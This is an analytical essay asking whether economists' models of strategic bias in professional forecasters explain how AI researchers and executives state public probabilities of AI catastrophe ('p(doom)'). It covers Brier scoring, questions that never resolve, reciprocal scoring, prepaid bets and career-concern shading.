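# Do the Known Biases of Professional Forecasters Apply to Public Estimates of AI Catastrophe?

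## Stated probabilities of AI catastrophe and the incentives of forecasters

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably severe catastrophe. AI researchers and online forums on AI risk had used the term for years, partly as a dark joke. It became widely known in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Hubinger works at the AI company Anthropic, where he leads the alignment science team, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

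Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw the post as either a public relations blunder or calculated fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, the colleague whose resignation had prompted the post, who alleged instead that executives and senior researchers soften their wording for the press and admit to more fear in private.

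Both complaints hold that the probability people state in public differs from the one they privately believe, but they disagree about which is higher. Economists have studied this difference for decades in professional forecasters of growth, inflation and company profits. They have proposed several reasons for it, including protecting a career, seeking publicity, following colleagues and serving an employer, each of which applies only under certain conditions. It is less clear than either complaint suggests whether those conditions hold for people who state a probability of AI catastrophe.

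### Held and stated probabilities

An expert's *held probability* is the probability the expert believes, all things considered. The *stated probability* is the number the expert gives an audience. *Strategic bias* is a gap between the two that exists because it benefits the expert or the expert's cause.

Write h for the held probability, s for the stated one, and r for the probability that a perfectly informed and impartial judge would assign. The total error in a public number then splits into two parts:

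s − r = (s − h) + (h − r)

Only the first bracket can contain strategic bias. If a researcher believes the risk is 40% and says so, but the true risk is 1%, the mistake is large but sincere, and all of it belongs in the second bracket. If ten years at an AI company have wrongly persuaded an engineer that the technology is harmless, his mistake belongs there too. His job may have biased his belief, but he reports that belief honestly.

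Some differences between the probability a person believes and the one they state are not strategic bias. Someone who believes 13% and says "ten or so" is rounding, which benefits nobody. A campaigner who believes 10% but says 30% to get a law passed does show strategic bias, even if she gains nothing herself, because the definition includes benefits to the speaker's cause.

Tim Harford, an economist who writes for the Financial Times, retold a story in September 2026 that shows how hard the first bracket is to observe. The court astrologer of Louis XI had made a prediction so accurate that it unsettled the king. Louis decided to execute him, but first asked him to predict his own death. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king. This answer saved his life. Whether it was strategically biased depends on what the astrologer really thought about the date of his death,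 which Louis could not check.

It also matters whether a forecaster is stating an all-things-considered probability or a first impression. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, said in a recorded session with the AI evaluation organisation METR in June 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50%. He explained that he gives 10 to 20% instead because other people think the risk is lower, and that figure takes account of the opinions of everybody he knows. His remark could mean that he hides his belief, or that he treats the lower estimates of informed colleagues as evidence, which is reasonable. In the second case, 10 to 20% is the probability he holds and the higher figure is only his first impression.

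### What speakers mean by doom

Readers can't tell whether a speaker has shaded a probability without knowing what event it refers to. Harford recalls that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for scoring expert predictions, dealt with vague experts by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting for the result. Most public statements of p(doom) lack a deadline, and many don't clearly define the outcome.

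Some speakers' estimates cover only the death of every human being. Others, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The choice of definition can more than double one person's figure. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, gave a probability of roughly 20% for a takeover by AI and roughly 50% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. The ten-year period begins at an event with no date. Hubinger's estimate also depends on a future development. MyJoyOnline reported that he called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about systems that might soon improve themselves.

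When an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for his p(doom) in September 2025, he said that he hated the term and then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) also reports that he gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". The two add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for a middling future. The 25% is hard to read as a considered estimate of extinction, although newspapers now print it beside figures that are.

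Different time limits distort comparisons between estimates as much as different outcomes do. Hinton told BBC radio in December 2024, as NDTV reported, that the chance of human extinction within thirty years was 10 to 20%. Hubinger's "above 10%" covers only one decade. If the risk were equal in every year, 10% over one decade would compound to about 27% over three (1 − 0.9³), well above Hinton's range. On the same assumption, Hinton's range comes to about 3.5% to 7% per decade. But the risk may not be equal in every year. Someone who expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a few years, and the outcome to be clear soon after, would put nearly all the danger in the first decade, and the two estimates would then roughly agree.

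Public estimates lose what precision they had as the press repeats them. When the BBC interviewer asked Hinton whether his view had changed from his earlier figure of 10%, he began his answer with "Not really". The Irish Examiner's headline, *'Godfather of AI' shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*, suggests that it had. On other occasions Hinton has given the same 10 to 20% as the probability of AI "taking over", which need not mean extinction, and Fortune quotes him calling the figure a "wild guess".

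Axios gives the probability of AI catastrophe estimated by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, as 99.99%, while *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives it as 99%. The lower figure implies a chance of survival a hundred times higher. Field also reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former AI chief, believes the probability is "effectively zero", but Axios attributes to him only a comparison with another risk, without a number. eWeek reports Elon Musk's 2024 estimate as a flat 20%, while Axios reports it as "as high as 20%", which would make 20% the top of a range. Reporting errors like these make what the public hears differ from what the expert believes, but they are not strategic bias because the expert did not cause them.

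| Speaker and role at the time | Number | Outcome | Time limit | Date and occasion | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", with no further definition | None | No date or occasion in the report | Axios |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, formerly of Meta | None | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | None | No date or occasion in the report | Axios |
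| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate, formerly of Google | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years | December 2024, BBC Radio 4's *Today* | NDTV |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI | 20% | AI destroys humanity | None | 2024, no occasion in the report | eWeek |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 17 September 2025, Axios AI+ DC Summit | Axios |
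| Evan Hubinger, alignment science lead at Anthropic | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | 8 September 2026, his own post on X | Axios |

The estimates in three of the six rows can be traced to the speaker's own words, in Hubinger's post, Amodei's on-stage interview and Hinton's radio interview. The other three are estimates that other people attribute to the speaker, so they deserve less weight in any argument about the speaker's motives.

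Some prominent people decline to give a number. Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) that the chance is "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be guessing. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 60% could both accurately say "not zero". Declining to give a number can reflect modesty about an unanswerable question, but it can also be convenient, and readers cannot tell which from the wording alone.

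### People who forecast for a living

Economists who write about professional forecasters mostly mean macroeconomic forecasters and equity analysts. Macroeconomic forecasters work at banks, consultancies, research institutes and universities, and predict national figures such as growth, inflation and unemployment. Central banks and private publishers collect these predictions in regular surveys and report the average, called the *consensus*. Equity analysts work mainly for brokers and investment banks. They predict the profits of particular companies and usually recommend whether to buy or sell the shares.

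Professional forecasters suit a study of incentives because they make many numerical, dated predictions that can later be checked against official figures. Alfred Cowles was already documenting the poor record of published stock tips in 1933. A single miss reveals almost nothing about a forecaster's motives, but when hundreds of misses lean the same way relative to the consensus, researchers can ask how the forecaster benefits from that pattern. Economists cannot directly observe the probabilities that forecasters privately hold, so they infer them from patterns in the record or by comparing signed surveys with anonymous ones.

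The standard theoretical treatment, *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011), is a handbook chapter that models forecasting as a game. All forecasters start with the same public information. Each then receives a private signal, which is evidence the others lack, and publishes a forecast. Once the true value is known, the market rewards each forecaster based on how the forecast compares with it.

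In this game, wanting to seem well informed gives a forecaster a reason to shade the forecast towards the consensus, while wanting to be the only person to get it right gives a reason to exaggerate. Forecasters are truthful only when the two motives exactly cancel, which Marinovic and colleagues call a "knife-edge case". So even forecasters whom the market checks every quarter are not honest by default, and a lack of checking cannot be the whole explanation for dishonest forecasts.

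Professional forecasters can earn money from their forecasts. Alan Greenspan and Laurence Meyer each ran an economic consultancy that sold forecasts before joining the board of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. The theory assumes that forecasters earn more when clients perceive them as accurate. Their pay therefore depends on accuracy only loosely, through clients' perceptions.

### How the AI expert differs

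An AI expert who states a p(doom) faces different incentives from a professional forecaster in nearly every respect. Hinton has stated his many times, but repeated answers to one question do not make a track record. Readers of inflation surveys know roughly how wrong such surveys tend to be and discount them accordingly, but few readers of Hubinger's post, which had 9.6 million views by MyJoyOnline's count, had any practice in discounting it. Axios observed that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, while people outside think of a one-in-ten chance that their plane will crash. A speaker who knows this can choose a number for how it will sound to the public.

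| | Macroeconomic forecaster | Equity analyst | AI expert stating a p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Monthly or quarterly, on the same few variables | Quarterly, for each company on the analyst's list | One question, whenever an interviewer asks it |
| Resolution (the moment when the outcome is known) | Official statistics, usually within a year or two | Company accounts, usually within months | Possibly never |
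| Pay tied to accuracy | Loosely, through reputation with clients and employers | Loosely, through reputation and promotion | No known link |
| Audience | Clients, policymakers, the business press | Investors, and the managers of the companies in question | The general public, legislators, investors, colleagues |
| Employer's stake in the answer | Usually small for any one figure | Often large, where the bank also wants the company's business | From none to very large, depending on the speaker |

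The bottom right-hand cell groups together the most varied cases. Hinton said he left Google in 2023 partly to speak freely about the dangers. Hubinger works for a company about to sell shares to the public. LeCun, in remarks to Axios reported by Fortune (2026), told people not to listen to chief executives, who have "a vested interest" in playing up the power of their products. He was talking about predictions of mass unemployment, but the argument applies just as easily to predictions of extinction. It also applies to LeCun, who was on Meta's payroll when he told the Wall Street Journal that the threat to humanity was "complete B.S.", as TechSpot reported, and who now has an AI company of his own. An employer's interest can favour a high estimate or a low one, so knowing that the interest exists isn't enough to tell which.

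### Testing whether a mechanism carries over

Each of the economists' explanations depends on certain conditions, so it applies to AI forecasts only if those conditions hold there. In the model of Marinovic and colleagues, the pull towards the consensus requires a consensus that the audience knows, a forecaster with private information, an audience that judges the quality of that information from the forecast, and a true value that eventually becomes known and can be compared with the forecast. Public discussion of AI risk arguably meets the first three conditions, at least in part, but it does not meet the fourth.

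If a condition is missing, the mechanism may stop. Or the audience may find a substitute, such as judging an expert by whether respected colleagues agree, in which case the pull could survive in a changed form and perhaps grow stronger. For each check, stated numbers may therefore drift up, drift down or stay where they are. Even if every condition holds, that shows only that a speaker had a reason to shade the number. Showing that Hubinger, LeCun or anyone else acted on such a reason requires evidence about that person.

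## What scoring does for honesty, and what is lost when a question never resolves

Unlike people who state a p(doom), economic forecasters can count on a date when the outcome will be known. An organiser can then pay them according to how close their forecasts came. If she uses a payment formula that economists call a *proper scoring rule*, forecasters earn the most, on average, by stating the probability they actually believe.

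### How the Brier score rewards an honest number

The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Once the outcome is known, the organiser records it as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the squared difference between that number and the stated probability, so lower is better. A forecaster who said 30% scores (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49 if the event happens and 0.30² = 0.09 if it doesn't.

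Beforehand, the forecaster can only work out the loss to expect on average, weighting the two cases by what he believes. With h for the held probability and s for the stated one:

expected loss = h(1 − s)² + (1 − h)s²

Suppose a researcher believes the risk is 10%. If he states 10%, his expected loss is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. If he states 30%, it is 0.1 × 0.49 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.13. In general, if he believes the probability is h and states s, his expected loss is h(1 − h) + (s − h)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event, and he can't reduce it by changing what he states. The second is the penalty for misstating his belief, and it is zero only when he states what he believes.

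Because the penalty is the square of the misstatement, small misstatements are penalised very little. The penalty for overstating by two percentage points is 0.0004, a hundredth of the penalty for overstating by twenty. The rule is weaker still at the low end, where many sceptics' estimates lie. Someone who believes 0.1% and states 1% has overstated the risk tenfold, yet the penalty is less than 0.0001. So even a proper scoring rule secures honesty only if the forecaster has nothing larger to gain elsewhere by stating a different number.

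### A question that nobody can mark

If the event is human extinction, the organiser can collect the fine only if it doesn't happen. The first half of the formula therefore drops out, and the researcher expects to lose only (1 − h)s². This is smallest when s is zero, whatever he believes, so a researcher who believes the probability is 10% and one who believes it is 90% would both do best by stating zero.

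| Expected loss for a forecaster who believes 10% | States 0% | States 10% | States 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser scores every outcome | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Organiser scores only if humanity survives | 0 | 0.009 | 0.081 |
| Nobody ever scores | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many speakers count disasters that leave survivors as catastrophes, which weakens the pull towards zero. Let q be the chance that, after a catastrophe, somebody still keeps score and the forecaster still cares. The estimate with the best expected score is then qh / (qh + 1 − h), where h is the probability he believes. If h is 10% and q is one half, that estimate is about 5.3%. The worse the catastrophe a speaker has in mind, the further this kind of scoring would pull his stated estimate below his belief.

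In practice no such scheme covers the numbers that experts give to journalists, so the bottom row of the table applies. Since every number carries the same penalty, an expert with no other motive has no reason to misstate their estimate. But because misstating it carries no extra penalty, even a slight benefit is enough to make an expert do so. Theory does not settle whether the stated number will be too high or too low, though one line of work predicts that unscored experts repeat the consensus.

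### How little survival teaches

The public can learn little about which expert is right from a few years without a catastrophe. Suppose one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% per decade, another puts it at 0.1%, and both think the risk is the same every year. The first expert gives a 94.9% chance (the square root of 0.9) of five years without a catastrophe, and the second gives 99.95%. Five such years therefore favour the lower estimate by only 0.9995 to 0.949, or about 1.05 to 1. A reader who began evenly undecided between the two experts should afterwards put about 51% on the second.

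At that rate, the evidence would take nearly three centuries to reach 20 to 1. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, favouring the first expert by 100 to 1, but people might not survive to use it.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people with opposed views. The concerned group, all specialists in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), put it at 0.12%. If the world reaches 2100 without a catastrophe, that will favour the sceptics' estimate by only about 1.25 to 1.

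Survival counts heavily against a very high estimate with a near deadline. Someone who gives 99% for the coming decade, with the same risk each year, leaves only a 10% chance of five years without a catastrophe. Five such years would favour the expert who gives 0.1% by about 10 to 1. Yampolskiy's reported figure is also about 99%, but the reports give no date for it, so no number of years without a catastrophe can contradict it.

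### Whether such numbers are fit for policy

A government might reasonably ignore these probabilities if nobody can check them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made that case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in 2024 and republished in 2026 with a new preface. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, they argue, readers would ask for their evidence, because a probability has no authority of its own. They think people forget this because most of the probabilities people see come from a tested method.

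Narayanan and Kapoor identify three ways a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic, one of which is induction from past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers. Choosing the comparison group always takes some judgement, but a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For human extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparison groups. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

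Another way to reach a probability is to deduce it from a trusted model. Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds because he knows the man is working through a short list of hiding places. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids because the system is purely physical. Nobody has such a model of AI development and how societies will respond to it, so a p(doom) is usually the forecaster's subjective judgement.

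They also object on grounds of legitimacy. Restricting the open release of AI models, for example, would burden people who benefit from them. In a liberal democracy, those people are owed a justification they could not reasonably reject, and an unexplained estimate of 10% does not provide one.

In the 2026 preface, Narayanan and Kapoor say they are not claiming that forecasters "intend to mislead", although they think the effect is misleading. Their complaint is about sincere error (h − r), so a researcher who believed the risk was 10% and reported that number would still fail their test. The technology newsletter Big Technology (2026) similarly calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" but grants that many people in Silicon Valley earnestly fear it.

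The usual reply, from decision theory, is that a government has to act or not act, and either choice treats the risk as above or below some level. Suppose a safeguard costs 1% of what a catastrophe would destroy and would halve the risk. It is worth buying if the risk exceeds 2%, so an official who thinks the risk is between 5% and 25% can decide despite the wide range. Imprecision matters only when the plausible range includes the threshold, as it does for an official torn between the two groups' estimates of 20% and 0.12%.

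Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, concede that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. They still expect that even modest improvements, limited to forecasts one to five years ahead, would save an enormous number of lives.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, and Narayanan advises a forecasting panel on AI. The two sides disagree about whether a government may impose burdens on people who reject the forecast, and the decision-theoretic reply does not answer that question. Officials who act on a subjective probability also give forecasters a reason to shade it, since the stated number now affects what the government does. Researchers have therefore looked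 for something else to score.

### Scoring smaller harms

One substitute is to ask about AI disasters small enough that people would survive to check the forecasts. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters with proven records, launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). For AIRO, the institute combines separate estimates made by large language models. Harford says the questions range from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. He points out that the smaller losses are observable and that we might well learn something about the larger risks from them.

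The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives human experts' figures for an AI catastrophe. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more detailed figures from a survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June of that year. The survey defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

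| Forecaster | Assumed pace of AI progress to 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Not specified | 0.3% | 2% |
| Human experts | Slow | 0.08% | 1% |
| Human experts | Rapid | 1% | 5% |
| AIRO's language models | Not specified | Below 0.5% | Below 5% |

Harford reports AIRO's figure for a catastrophe from any cause as 8.5% by 2050. The AI figures are all far below Hubinger's 10% within a decade, and they also refer to a defined event and a date. Those details are easily lost, even in the launch post. It says Amodei put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%, although he specified neither extinction nor a time limit.

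The same survey asked about a much smaller harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. If such an event occurs, both experts and superforecasters think there is an even chance it will happen by 2035. An organiser could therefore score these forecasts within a normal career.

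But a good score on small harms may be weak evidence of accuracy on large ones. In this survey the superforecasters gave a slightly higher chance of a smaller disaster than the experts did, while the mostly superforecaster group in Rosenberg's study gave a far lower chance of an existential one than the specialists there. The two studies had different participants, so the comparison is loose. An AI accident that killed a hundred people would support the superforecasters' estimate on the first question but would be little evidence for or against the 0.12% that Rosenberg's group gave for an existential catastrophe. Scoring accident forecasts also doesn't test whether a forecaster's p(doom) is honest. An expert could forecast accidents candidly for years, build a reputation on those forecasts, and shade her p(doom) without hurting her score.

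Language models have no careers to protect, so some human motives for dishonesty don't apply to them. But their developers are among the companies with the most at stake, and the models were trained on text that includes the public estimates whose honesty is in doubt. The institute reports that the best models now approach superforecasters in accuracy. That accuracy was measured on questions with known answers, so, as with human forecasters, it may not carry over from small harms to large ones.

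### Asking about nearer dates

A question about 2030 will resolve sooner than one about the century, but the event can still be unclear. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 experts revised their answers over several rounds. For 2025 to 2030, assuming policy continued as usual, the experts on average gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and 16.6% from competition between developers and states. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 0.3% for roughly the same years. Some of that seventy-fold gap may be real disagreement, but its size suggests that the two panels were mostly picturing different events.

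Even a carefully worded question can produce an awkward result. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

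In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to choose near-term questions whose answers would change the estimate of a distant outcome. They interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters and drew 75 questions from the interviews. A conditional tree links an early event to the final outcome. Suppose an expert believes a warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing by 2028, and that the risk of catastrophe is 30% if it appears and 5% if it doesn't. Her overall probability of catastrophe is then 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

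By 2028 an organiser can score an expert's 20% probability that the warning sign will appear, but not her estimates of catastrophe with and without it. If she wants to state 30% overall, she can raise those two estimates to 70% and 20% without affecting her score (0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%). Her tree still commits her to lowering her overall estimate to 20% if the sign doesn't appear, so if she goes on saying 30%, anyone can see that she has departed from it.

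### Paying experts to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring judges forecasts against other people's answers instead of the outcome, so it can be used on questions that never resolve. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into separate teams, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If a forecaster expects the other team to work hard and report honestly, their best guess at that team's answer is their own best guess at the truth.

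A June 2021 experiment tested reciprocal scoring on questions that did resolve. It asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, share prices and temperatures. One group was told its answers would get a Brier score, another was promised a score for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group was told nobody would score it. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. The two scored groups were statistically indistinguishable, and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, Brier scoring did slightly better than reciprocal scoring. The control group also spent less time on the task, a median of 37 minutes against 41 and 44 in the scored groups.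 Scoring therefore seems to have increased effort, though it may not have made the forecasts more honest. People who state a p(doom) have neither kind of score as an incentive.

Karger and colleagues admit that their method has several weaknesses. In their own example, three forecasters win a prize if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all write zero, all copy a figure from a quick web search, or all do the serious modelling, and none of them would gain by being the only one to change. The careful answer becomes the sole stable one only if they know that at least one of them always works hard. Friends on opposite teams could also collude.

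Private information is a more serious difficulty for AI. A forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't will earn more by ignoring it. The proposed remedy is to make the teams large. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only about 0.5%. That works for an article in an obscure language, but not for an unreleased model's test results, which a company keeps confidential and outsiders may have no chance of finding.

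Reciprocal scoring also causes problems when forecasters know they disagree. In the model behind the method, a forecaster states a weighted average of her own best estimate and the estimate she expects from the other panel, and a larger prize puts more weight on the second. The two are the same if she thinks the other panel is unbiased. An AI safety researcher who believes the risk is 20% and expects a panel of superforecasters to state 2% would state 11% if the weights were equal, and 5.6% if the panel's expected answer had four times the weight of her own estimate. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament nonetheless used reciprocal scoring for extinction questions.

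The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, targets honesty more directly. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. The organiser rewards answers that turn out more common than the group predicted, and separately rewards accurate predictions. Suppose 40% of experts say the risk is above 5%, while the group on average predicted that 30% would. That answer earns a positive score, the logarithm of 0.40/0.30, and the opposite answer earns a negative one. This should encourage honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think, so she tends to expect it to be more common than people who disagree with her do. She should therefore expect her true opinion to be more common than the group predicts. Karger and colleagues cite work by Frank and others showing that the method improved honesty in online surveys.

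The proof assumes that respondents start with the same background beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned. People in the AI debate often belong to camps with different starting points, and each camp may misjudge how common its view is. Honesty is also the best strategy only for respondents who expect others to be honest. And the payment applies only to the survey, so an executive could answer truthfully for a small reward and give a different number on stage the next day, where the rewards are larger.

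### Bets paid in advance

A pessimist gains nothing from an ordinary bet on extinction, because they could never collect. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early advocate of the view that AI will probably destroy humanity, avoided this problem by having the optimist pay first (Caplan, 2017). Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI beyond human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still walking on the Earth's surface.

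An observer can infer little about Yudkowsky's belief from his accepting the bet without knowing the real interest rate at which he could otherwise borrow. Over thirteen years, $100 becomes $200 in real terms at about 5.5% a year, and Caplan called the deal primarily a bet that real rates would stay below that. If i is Yudkowsky's yearly real borrowing rate, he breaks even when his probability of doom by 2030 equals 1 − (1 + i)¹³ / 2. That probability is 50% at a rate of zero, about 35% at 2%, and about zero at 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the arrangement differed from any other loan.

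Yudkowsky discouraged a literal reading of the bet. He explained below the post that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his, and that he wanted to use Caplan's luck to benefit the world. He wrote that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance".

Raising the stakes would make the motive clearer but would add credit risk. *Betting on bad futures*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relays an earlier version of the prepaid bet by the economist Garett Jones, and a commenter there objects that expecting doom next year is a reason not to trust someone with a loan. The pessimist benefits from being right only if he spends the money before the end, and then he may be unable to repay it if he is wrong.

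Caplan reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that nobody after Yudkowsky asked him for the terms he had given Yudkowsky until Greg Colbourn did. Colbourn also took the pessimist's side of a larger wager, which the other party announced in a post titled *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*. In the discussion of that post, Colbourn wrote that the bet's signalling value mattered a good deal to him and that a smaller sum would not have had the same impact. A stake of €10,000 is large enough to suggest that he is sincere, but because he chose the amount partly for its effect on an audience, we cannot infer his probability of catastrophe directly from it.

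## Career concerns: protecting a reputation for being well informed

Few professional forecasters are paid through a scoring rule or a bet, so most depend on clients and employers believing they are well informed. Economists call the wish to impress those people *career concerns*. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen argued in 2006 that a forecaster with career concerns does better to publish a number other than her best estimate, even though no other number will come closer to the truth on average.

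### Why a forecaster gains by shading

The handbook chapter by Marinovic and colleagues sets out the argument for a quantity that everyone will eventually observe, such as next year's growth rate. Call it x. Everyone has read the same newspapers and official statistics, so everyone starts with the same expectation, µ. The forecaster also has a private signal, s, which equals x plus a random error. The weight each deserves depends on its *precision*, the inverse of its variance. With v for the precision of the common expectation and τ for the precision of the signal, her best estimate is a weighted average:

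E = (vµ + τs) / (v + τ)

An honest forecaster publishes E. Neither she nor her audience knows exactly how good her signals are, and τ is only the quality they both expect. The audience would like to learn how good the signals are because it pays for good ones.

The audience learns nothing about her from the part of the forecast that repeats the newspapers. If it trusts her to be honest, it therefore works backwards from her published forecast, f, to the signal she must have had:

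s = [(v + τ)f − vµ] / τ

Once x becomes known, the audience compares this signal with it. The closer they are, the better informed she looks.

She can see a problem coming. An unusual signal is probably unusual partly by error, so she doesn't expect x to equal s. She expects it to equal E, somewhere between s and µ. If she publishes E, the audience will credit her with a signal that she herself expects to miss by s − E. Writing ŝ for the signal the audience credits her with, the squared miss she should expect is

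1/(v + τ) + (ŝ − E)²

Like the expected Brier loss, this splits into an unavoidable part and a penalty. The Brier penalty disappears when the forecaster states what she believes, but this one disappears when the audience thinks her signal, taken alone, was equal to what she believes. To give that impression she has to publish

f = (vµ + τE) / (v + τ)

which is closer to µ than E is. She has counted the common expectation twice. The audience concludes that she arrived at E from private information alone, and so takes her to be better informed than she is.

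### The size of the pull, by analogy

An example with a p(doom) works best in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds, because ordinary averages behave badly for probabilities close to zero. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 1% has log-odds of about −4.6. Suppose an expert's audience expects 1%, her private evidence alone would suggest 50%, and the two are equally precise. Her honest estimate is halfway between them, at −2.3, or about 9%. The estimate she gives publicly is shaded halfway from her honest estimate to the audience's expectation, at about −3.4, or 3%.

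The distortion depends on how much her own evidence deserves to count.

| Weight her private signal deserves | Held probability | Stated to an audience that trusts her |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 9% | 3% |
| 90% | 39% | 29% |

An expert's honest forecast lies between her own signal and the consensus, close to the signal if her evidence is strong and close to the consensus if it is weak. If the public had no expectation (v = 0), the honest forecast would equal the signal and no expert would have a reason to shade her forecast.

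The pull towards colleagues' expectations also affects sceptics. Suppose a man's colleagues expect 10% and his own evidence suggests 0.1%, again with equal precision. He believes about 1% but would state about 3.3%. The woman who believes 9% states 3%, so a newspaper that printed both stated estimates would report a consensus, even though their beliefs differ ninefold.

These figures are only an analogy. In the model, the forecaster predicts a quantity such as growth, and everyone later learns its true value from official statistics. But a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and nobody will ever observe its true log-odds.

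### What happens once the audience catches on

Readers who expect shading will correct for it. If they know that experts in her position shade 9% to 3%, they will treat a stated 3% as a sign of a 50% signal, and the shading will no longer help her. She then has to shade further, to about 1.8%, and if readers allow for that too, to about 1.3%. No rule that gives each signal its own exact number is stable, because whatever readers expect, she does better by moving a little closer to µ.

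According to Marinovic and colleagues, the forecaster can credibly tell the audience whether her signal lies above or below the common expectation, but not by how much. An audience that understands this isn't misled on average, but it learns less than she knows. They find it paradoxical that the wish to look like a good forecaster has made her a poor one. A group of London dustmen, who presumably had no reputations as forecasters to protect, did surprisingly well at forecasting the economy, according to a report in The Economist that Marinovic and colleagues mention.

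So the theory offers two explanations for a low public number. While readers take numbers at face value, experts with alarming evidence understate it. Once readers grow suspicious, they stop believing precise numbers, and only a coarse statement like "higher than most people think" is still informative. Lila Ibrahim's "not zero" is extremely coarse.

### When nobody will observe the outcome

In the derivation, the audience eventually compares the forecaster's signal with the truth. This limits the shading, because a forecaster who ignored good evidence would often turn out wrong. Without that comparison, according to Marinovic and colleagues, forecasters who care only about reputation would always report the common expectation. Poor signals scatter more widely than good ones, so an audience that can't check a signal against the truth will suspect that one far from µ is poor. Forecasters therefore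 protect their reputation best by appearing to have received a signal of exactly µ. In the example, the expert who believes 9% and the one who believes 1.6% would both say 1%.

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, reach the opposite conclusion for a manager who decides how much to invest in a project and wants to seem like a fast learner. The manager knows how good his information is, and his superiors judge him by his decisions without waiting for the results.

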